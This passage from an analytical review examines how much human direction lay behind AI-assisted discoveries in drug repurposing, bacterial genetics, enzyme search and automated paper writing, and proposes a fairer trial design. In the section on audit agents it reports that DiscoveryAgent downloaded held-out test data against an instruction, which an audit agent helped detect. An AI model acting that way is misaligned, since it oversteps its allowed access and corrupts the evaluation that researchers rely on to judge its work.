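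The combinations were mostly synergistic in MOLM-13 cells. In KG-1a cells, which have a mutation linked to chemotherapy resistance, some were synergistic and others antagonistic. The combinations therefore did worse in KG-1a, even though KIRA6 did best in that line. If the researchers had used only one of the two lines, they would have formed a quite different impression of the system.

Experts spent the four hours mentioned earlier on this part of the study, with less than one hour going to the prompt and about three to the final selection. Gottweis and colleagues say the liver and bacterial studies needed similar amounts of expert time.

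These figures apparently leave out the time people spent compiling the list of approved drugs and writing the clinical framework. A scientist who used the procedure for another disease would probably have to repeat some of that preparation.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) uses Co-Scientist's leukaemia study as a worked example of how to word a claim of discovery. It accepts the statement that Co-Scientist generated candidates, some of which acted against particular leukaemia cell lines in a test that experts guided, but rejects the statement that the system discovered new treatments. The accepted wording fits the evidence, and Gottweis and colleagues themselves warn that success in cells does not guarantee success in patients.

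### Liver fibrosis

Scientists at Stanford University asked Co-Scientist a narrower question, which was what epigenetic changes might be good targets for treating liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term liver damage. Epigenetic changes are chemical changes that affect how a cell uses its genes without altering the DNA sequence. Experts chose three of the top-ranked hypotheses, and Co-Scientist identified drugs that act on each target.

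Guan, Inchai and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, tested the drugs on organoids, tiny clusters of several types of human liver cell. They imaged the organoids repeatedly to track scarring and toxicity. Two of the system's three drugs significantly reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. One was vorinostat, which US regulators have already approved for a type of cancer.

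The team tested 14 drugs in all, but three drugs are too few to compare the system's success rate with a specialist's. Someone with a one-in-three success rate would still succeed with at least two of three choices about 26% of the time.

The researchers also did much of the narrowing before the run began by asking only about epigenetic targets, which ruled out most of the ways to treat a scarred liver. Other laboratories had studied HDAC inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes vorinostat, against fibrosis for years. Specialists were therefore probably not very surprised by vorinostat, although Gottweis and colleagues present it as an example of an unexpected connection between cancer and liver disease. The system's contribution was to pick vorinostat out from the alternatives, which is useful when each test takes skilled work.

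### Bacterial gene transfer

In the third study, José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs, the mobile DNA elements described earlier, reach so many species of bacteria. They had already worked out the answer but had not yet published it. Two days later, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their main finding, that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of many different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Both the discovery and the comparison appeared in *Cell* in 2025.

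A phage particle has a shell that holds DNA, called a capsid, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail largely determines which bacteria the particle can enter. A capsid-forming PICI (cf-PICI) makes its own capsid but has to take its tail from a phage. If it can use tails from phages that infect different species, it can enter those species too.

Much of this was already in print. In 2023 the same group published a paper whose title says that these elements steal phage tails to spread. *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that the team had given this paper to the system. In 2023 the researchers thought a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages in the same cell, but they later found that its capsids can also pick up tails outside the cell.

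A critic can therefore argue that little remained to discover. The earlier paper had already covered the tails, and the prompt contrasted cf-PICIs with related elements that do not spread so widely. The system only had to suggest that the tails could come from more kinds of phage. It may even have reached this idea by not accounting for a restriction that the scientists took seriously.

Penadés agreed that all the facts were published, but said they were in separate pieces that the system had put together. His reply is fair because many good hypotheses are new combinations of known facts. The combination was unpublished, so Co-Scientist couldn't have looked it up.

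The test was still much easier than ordinary research because the scientists knew that the question had a good answer and which earlier work was relevant. A group without the answer might have attached different papers or asked about the bacteria's defences instead. It would also have had to choose among the system's hypotheses, whereas the Imperial team could recognise the right one immediately. The few hours that experts spent on this study are therefore a poor guide to how long such a choice would normally take.

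One of the other hypotheses may be better evidence that the system is useful. Penadés told the BBC that Co-Scientist had offered four more and that all of them made sense. He said his group had never considered one of them and was now working on it. The system therefore changed what the laboratory studied, although he was describing a new line of work, not a result.

A single success can't show how often Co-Scientist would reach an unpublished answer. The rediscovery benchmark described earlier covers many more cases, and its results were less encouraging.

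### Robin's eye-disease study

FutureHouse's researchers left more of the steps to Robin. They chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, and Robin chose the mechanism to target, the laboratory test and the candidate drugs. People then did all the physical work. They grew the cells, applied the drugs and measured how well the cells cleared waste.

Robin analysed the measurements and proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, which people also carried out. The results pointed to ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. The study's main drug candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. It made cultured cells clear more waste, but this does not show that it helps patients see.

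The researchers set the question only broadly, by naming a disease, but experts' preferences also affected the drug ranking through the judge's prompt.

### Kosmos and a missed column

Scientists set the question for Kosmos by supplying the data and an objective. Its developers presented seven discoveries from work with outside scientists. Three reproduced findings that people had already reported in manuscripts, which Kosmos did not access during its runs. As in the bacterial study, scientists could recognise a correct answer by comparing it with one they already had.

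In one project, Kosmos overlooked a column in the dataset until a scientist corrected the mistake. Such an omission is hard to detect from a finished report because the conclusion can be incomplete even when every analysis is correct.

This kind of correction takes little time but can redirect the whole analysis. It also complicates any claim that the system made the discovery by itself. If the final result depends on the neglected column, the scientist contributed a necessary step, even if Kosmos wrote all the code.

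### How people picked the workshop papers

For the second version of The AI Scientist, the researchers chose the workshop theme and revised the prompt. People then read the papers the system wrote and picked three to submit, considering both quality and variety. One of the three passed peer review.

The selection greatly affects what the result means. If only one in ten of a system's papers is good enough for a workshop, a batch of 20 has an 88% chance of containing at least one that is, and an experienced researcher has a fair chance of finding it. A journal editor who received all 20 would have a very different opinion of the system from one who received only the best three.

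Sakana AI was open about the selection, and people did not rewrite the papers. The result shows that the system can produce a paper that passes workshop review, but not how often it does so. Workshops also accept a much larger share of papers than the main conferences do.

The choice of venue also helped determine what counted as success. The workshop welcomed negative and unexpected results, so an experiment that failed to improve anything could still make a suitable paper. The same system would have faced a harder test at a conference that mainly rewards better performance.

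### Co-Scientist's four projects of August 2026

Human control varied across the four projects of Google DeepMind's extended Co-Scientist, from materials science, where people led the work, to computer science, where they left it to the system.

The amount of autonomy in a project probably reflects how easily someone can check the results as well as how capable the system is.

A person may have chosen the question even when the system ran the project from start to finish, as with The AI Scientist-v2.

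### Anthropic's 950 agents

Anthropic makes a stronger claim of autonomy for its molecular biology result of September 2026. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that the company's model, Claude, made the discovery autonomously, with only high-level direction from scientists.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, explains that the team gave Claude one short brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and bacteria often use them to defend against viruses. With this brief, people chose the enzyme family, the database and the aim of finding something new.

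The agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They collected about 200,000 clusters of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to review, or about one for every 188 families scored. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) gives the number of reports as 20.

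The discovery came from a side investigation. While reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme, an agent noticed a repeating pattern. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. Nobody had told it to look for repeats there, so the agents had considerable freedom within the brief. According to Recul, Gustavo Sudre of King's College London considers this a real change because an agent took a broad direction and used its own judgement about what mattered in the data.

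The system, which Anthropic calls ART, consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 repeats. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic's scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on one phage, these made up up to 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But the scientists have not shown what ART does or whether its reverse transcriptase is active, and there is no evidence that ART can edit genes.

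Some biologists think Anthropic understates the human contribution. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and described such systems as good at grunt work when experts direct them. Expertise could have mattered in choosing a promising enzyme family before the run and in deciding what to test afterwards. Anthropic says that only a handful of known systems share ART's features and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA, so a search in this area was more likely than most to find something people would care about.

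A dispute over who found the pattern first makes credit harder to assign. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who used Claude extensively during his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and says he can't demonstrate that it did. He suspects that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the company's description implies.

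The agreement between the two findings is not enough to show that information leaked, because the pattern is in viral DNA and two careful searches could both find it. Outsiders can't yet compare Mestre's unpublished work with Anthropic's, and the company did not respond to CNN's request for comment. A match with unpublished human work counted as a success for the AI in the bacterial study, but in this case it counts against the claim that the AI was first.

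The scientists set the subject, and the agents chose which lead to pursue. The instruction strongly influenced the search, since one about another family of enzymes would almost certainly not have led to ART. But the scientists could not have asked for this particular pattern, because they didn't know it was there.

### Who made which decision

| Case | Who set the question | What the system chose | Who chose what to test or publish |
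|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs | Researchers and clinicians | Ranked drugs and combinations | Experts, including five of the top 30 drugs |
| Liver fibrosis | Stanford scientists, who asked for epigenetic targets | Targets and matching drugs | Experts, who chose three hypotheses |
| Bacterial gene transfer | Imperial scientists, who knew the answer | Ranked explanations | The scientists had already done the experiments |
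| Robin | Researchers, who named the disease | Mechanism, test, drugs and follow-up | Researchers, working from Robin's proposals |
| Kosmos | Scientists, who supplied data and an objective | Hypotheses and analyses | Scientists, who checked the findings |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | Researchers, who set the theme and revised the prompt | Ideas, experiments and text | Researchers, who submitted three papers |
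| Co-Scientist, August 2026 | Human involvement varied by project | Most in computer science, least in materials science | Human involvement varied by project |
| Anthropic's agents | Anthropic's scientists, in one brief | Which enzymes and patterns to pursue | Scientists, who reviewed the reports |

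## Experiments comparing steered and unsteered runs

The published discoveries have no matching run without the scientists' direction, so we can't tell how much the scientists' decisions mattered. A few studies do compare runs with and without human direction. Most report some benefit from it, but the runs usually differed in other ways too.

### Predicting the effects of protein mutations

Queen and colleagues ran DiscoveryAgent twice on the same task, predicting how swapping one amino acid for another affects a protein's function. The training data covered about 556,000 mutated proteins from 217 laboratory assays. In one run, a machine-learning scientist with experience in protein modelling chose or edited the hypotheses between rounds. In the other, the system chose its own.

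Each run produced one predictive model, which the researchers tested on about 141,000 mutated proteins they had held back. For each assay, they calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects. The median correlation was 0.551 for the steered model and 0.531 for the unsteered one. The steered model did better on 134 of the 217 assays, or 62%.

The scientist had steered the system towards learning the effects of mutations directly from the assay measurements. Its model combined 98 features, including the protein's structure and the chemical difference between the two amino acids. The unsteered run instead combined the scores of existing models and learned how much weight to give each. The steered run therefore took the approach the scientist wanted, but one unsteered run isn't enough to tell how often the system would have found that approach without steering.

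The evidence for steering is weaker than the number of assays makes it look, because all 217 assays compare the same two models, each from one run. The steered model is probably better than the unsteered one, since a difference this consistent is very unlikely to come from the choice of test proteins (p = 0.0006). But one run of each doesn't show whether steering usually produces better models.

Suppose the median correlation has a standard deviation of 0.02 across repeat runs, a figure invented for illustration. Even if steering had no effect, the steered run would beat the unsteered one by at least 0.02 about a quarter of the time.

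The steered run also had a stronger model writing its code. It used Claude Opus 4.6 for the first eight of its 11 rounds, while the unsteered run used Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the same study, a plain coding agent with no scientist scored 0.530 with Opus and 0.505 with Sonnet. That gap isn't statistically significant, but it is larger than the gap between the steered and unsteered runs. The steered run was also allowed more queries near the end. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't credit the improvement to steering alone because of these differences.

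### Audit agents and informed steering

Another problem with the unsteered run was that DiscoveryAgent downloaded some of the test data, despite an instruction not to. An audit agent helped uncover this. The researchers found the round in which it happened, went back to an earlier saved state and continued with stricter controls. A scientist who didn't know about the download could easily have steered the project towards whatever looked good because of the leaked data.

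Queen and colleagues' study of planted errors is weaker evidence that audit agents make steering better informed. Reviewers with an audit agent found an average of 3.50 of the 36 errors planted in a paper, while reviewers with only the paper and code found 0.25. Even the reviewers with audit agents therefore missed about 90% of the errors. The other group could not use any AI tools, and an ordinary coding agent might have closed much of the gap.

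An automated test gives a better idea of how much DiscoveryAgent's saved record matters. An AI auditor had to find 25 altered claims among 50. Its F1 score was 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report. F1 combines the share of altered claims the auditor caught with the share of its flagged claims that had been altered. The record clearly helps an auditor find claims that contradict it. The test doesn't measure whether the analysis made sense, which a scientist also needs to know when choosing the next hypothesis.

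### Feedback at different stages

*Agent Laboratory* (2025) describes an early system that can write a paper from a person's research idea. In autonomous mode, the person supplies only the idea. In co-pilot mode, they also review the work after each stage and either let the system continue or ask it to repeat the stage with their notes. *AgentRxiv* (2025), a later project built on the same system, cites the original study as evidence that co-pilot mode can improve research quality.

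Co-pilot mode has a built-in advantage because any stage the person sends back gets a second attempt. A fairer comparison would give the autonomous mode the same number of attempts, perhaps with a generic request to improve the work. Higher quality also doesn't show that the steering worked, because feedback could make a paper more rigorous while moving it further from the question the researcher cared about.

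*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial that varies when feedback arrives. The system tested takes 23 stages to turn an idea into a paper. The researchers ran it on ten machine-learning topics in seven modes, using scripted expert advice instead of live scientists. The table's last column counts papers that scored at least 5 out of 10, with unfinished papers counted as failures.

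| Mode | Stages with human input | Papers completed | Average score of completed papers | Topics with a passing paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 8 of 10 | 4.03 | 2 of 10 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 of 10 | 4.28 | 3 of 10 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft, final quality check | 6 of 10 | 5.08 | 3 of 10 |
| Gate-Only | Literature, experiment design, final quality check | 10 of 10 | 5.03 | 5 of 10 |
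| CoPilot | All six stages named above | 8 of 10 | 7.27 | 7 of 10 |
| Thorough | Eight stages, at the boundaries between phases | 7 of 10 | 4.86 | 3 of 10 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 10 of 10 | 5.19 | 5 of 10 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that well-placed advice works better than either full autonomy or constant oversight. Advice given only early or only late helped little, but giving it at both stages worked well. This is plausible because early advice can prevent a useless experiment and late advice can keep the paper from claiming too much. On one topic, the unsteered system compared eight ways of testing a model, got identical results for all of them, and still wrote the paper. The scripted advice included a request to check that the methods gave different results.

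That advice described the exact problem that ruined the unsteered paper. If whoever wrote it had already seen the unsteered run, they were better prepared than a scientist steering a live run would be.

The results are also noisy. Post-Experiment runs get no advice until the experiments are over, so until then they are identical to Full-Auto runs. Yet four of them failed to produce a paper, compared with two Full-Auto runs. Most failures in the trial happened because the experiments produced no usable data, so this difference is probably due to chance. If chance can change the count by two, CoPilot's lead of seven topics to five over Gate-Only could easily be chance too, though its lead of seven to two over Full-Auto is harder to explain that way.

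Step-by-Step's poor result is puzzling because Liu and colleagues write that each mode received the same advice at the stages it covered. Step-by-Step should therefore have had all of CoPilot's advice plus some approvals. They think the approvals added noise. But they also describe Step-by-Step's interventions as mostly approvals, so it may have received less useful advice. If so, the trial varied the content of the feedback as well as its timing.

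The scoring may favour some modes too. For the topic with identical results, the scores of 4 for Full-Auto and 8 for CoPilot came from the system's own final quality check, one of the stages where CoPilot receives advice. Running the autonomous system three times per topic and keeping the best paper also helped. The average score was then 5.62, higher than for any mode except CoPilot in the single-run trial, but only three of the ten papers passed.

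Liu and colleagues also compared CoPilot with Full-Auto on 25 topics, using separate AI reviewers to assess the code, the experiments and the analysis. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1 and Full-Auto scored 0.596. The AI Scientist-v2, running on the same LLM, scored 0.419. The advice still helped, but much less than the difference in system design between Full-Auto and The AI Scientist-v2.

### A stored model of one researcher's taste

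In their project on four-legged robots, Zhang and colleagues replaced live feedback with a program called kkanbu. The program stores one researcher's views about what is worth studying, partly drawn from interviews, and answers the agents' questions in that researcher's voice. The agents consulted it when choosing what to search for, what experiment to run, what to analyse and where to go next. In a second version of the project, the agents made these decisions themselves. They ran 45 experiments with kkanbu and 34 without it.

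Consulting kkanbu didn't clearly improve the scores. On the weighted success score described earlier, the best newly trained policy scored 91.0 without kkanbu and 88.5 with it. The version with kkanbu reached 92.4 by adding a filter that changes the robot's commands to avoid collisions, without retraining the policy. But the researchers chose the best of five filter settings using the same test, so that score is probably a little too high. The hypotheses weren't more accurate with kkanbu either. Experiments contradicted 20 of 27 with it and 19 of 27 without it.

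Including kkanbu seemed to change the direction of the research. The stored profile listed four areas to explore: the data, the model's built-in assumptions, the training objective, and adjustments made after training. The version with kkanbu explored all four and ran five experiments on adjustments after training, while the version without kkanbu ran none. The counts alone are weak evidence, since all five would fall in the version with more experiments by chance about 5% of the time, and more often if one led to another. The transcripts are stronger evidence because they show that kkanbu proposed the collision filter.

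It also carried lessons between lines of research. Without it, seven lines separately found the same flaw in the robot's training examples before one of them fixed it.

A different researcher ran each version, so some of these differences may come from the researchers. Both versions also shared a score and a set of rules that already reflected much of the same taste, which probably made kkanbu's effect look smaller.

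This counts as human steering to the extent that kkanbu's answers match what the researcher would have said. Even if they match, the researcher gave their preferences before the run and couldn't revise them after a surprising result, so kkanbu is closer to a very detailed goal than to feedback. An easy follow-up would be to list the four areas in the written goal and run the system without kkanbu. If it then explored all four, one extra sentence in the goal would have been enough to broaden the search.

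### Starting from an expert's guess

Gottweis and colleagues had Co-Scientist revise experts' best guesses, and the revised guesses eventually received higher Elo ratings than the system's own hypotheses. This might suggest that expert input leads to better hypotheses.

The test is circular because the Ranking agent both guided the revisions and measured the improvement. If it gave longer proposals higher ratings, revision would make the experts' guesses longer and raise their ratings whether or not the science improved.

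The ratings also don't show how much of each expert's idea remained. After several revisions, a hypothesis might keep the expert's protein but propose a different mechanism, in which case the expert would have supplied a starting point without steering the result.

Specialists could compare the final hypotheses from steered and unsteered runs without knowing which were which. The expert who made the original guess could not be one of them, because they would probably recognise their own idea.

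### A better experiment

A better trial would recruit many scientists, each with a goal from their own research. The system would work up to a fixed point, save its state and show the scientist its progress. The scientist would then write instructions for the next stage. DiscoveryAgent already saves its state, so researchers could use it to start nine continuations from the same point:

- three with the scientist's instructions
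- three with no instructions
- three with instructions from another LLM that has read the same record

Starting all runs from the same point removes the effects of chance differences that arose earlier, and repeating each condition accounts for the usual variation between runs. The third condition shows whether the scientist's knowledge matters or whether any sensible comment would help.

Every continuation, steered or unsteered, should use the same model and the same amount of computation. In Wu and Hsieh's hotel-search project, people spent about a month and 150 GPU-hours on their improved model, then the AI loop spent about a week and 1,650 GPU-hours improving it further. Nobody gave a team of people the same extra computing time, so it's hard to tell how much of the later gain came from the agents. Wu and Hsieh acknowledge that they can't rule out the extra computation as an explanation.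 Their scientist also redirected the loop at times, and there was no parallel run without the redirection for comparison.

To measure steering, independent specialists could read a scientist's instructions and the results of two continuations, then guess which continuation had received the instructions. If they were right only half the time, the instructions would have had no visible effect. To measure merit, researchers could test the best hypotheses from each continuation without telling the experimenters which continuation each came from. The two measures could disagree, because a scientist can successfully steer a system towards a bad idea.

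The sample size should be the number of scientists, however many hypotheses or assays each project includes, so the protein comparison has a sample size of one. For an 80% chance of detecting a benefit, the trial would need about 85 scientists if steering gave the better result for 65% of them, or about 20 if it did so for 80%.

The same design could test the effect of the goal's wording or of the criteria. No published comparison seems to vary either one alone. To test the wording, researchers could run the ALS goal with and without a sentence defining "cause". To test the criteria, they could use the system in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025), which has three modes. People can revise both the objectives and the analysis in the first mode and comment only on the analysis in the second, while the third is fully automatic. Comparing the first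 two would show what direct control over the objectives adds.

The trial should also record what kind of help each scientist gives. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes a system for materials research, has separate categories for changing the goal, supplying missing information, restricting the method and stopping the work. In its case study, people chose which proposal to pursue, but they also made practical decisions, such as which hardware to use for calculations of different sizes. Counting those practical decisions as steering would exaggerate how much people directed the science.

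For computational research, the runs could be fairly cheap. Liu and colleagues report LLM costs of about $3 to $15 per run, so nine continuations for each of 85 scientists would cost roughly $2,300 to $11,500 at similar prices. The scientists' time would be harder to obtain. If each gave four hours, the trial would need 340 hours from specialists, plus the time of the people who judge the results.
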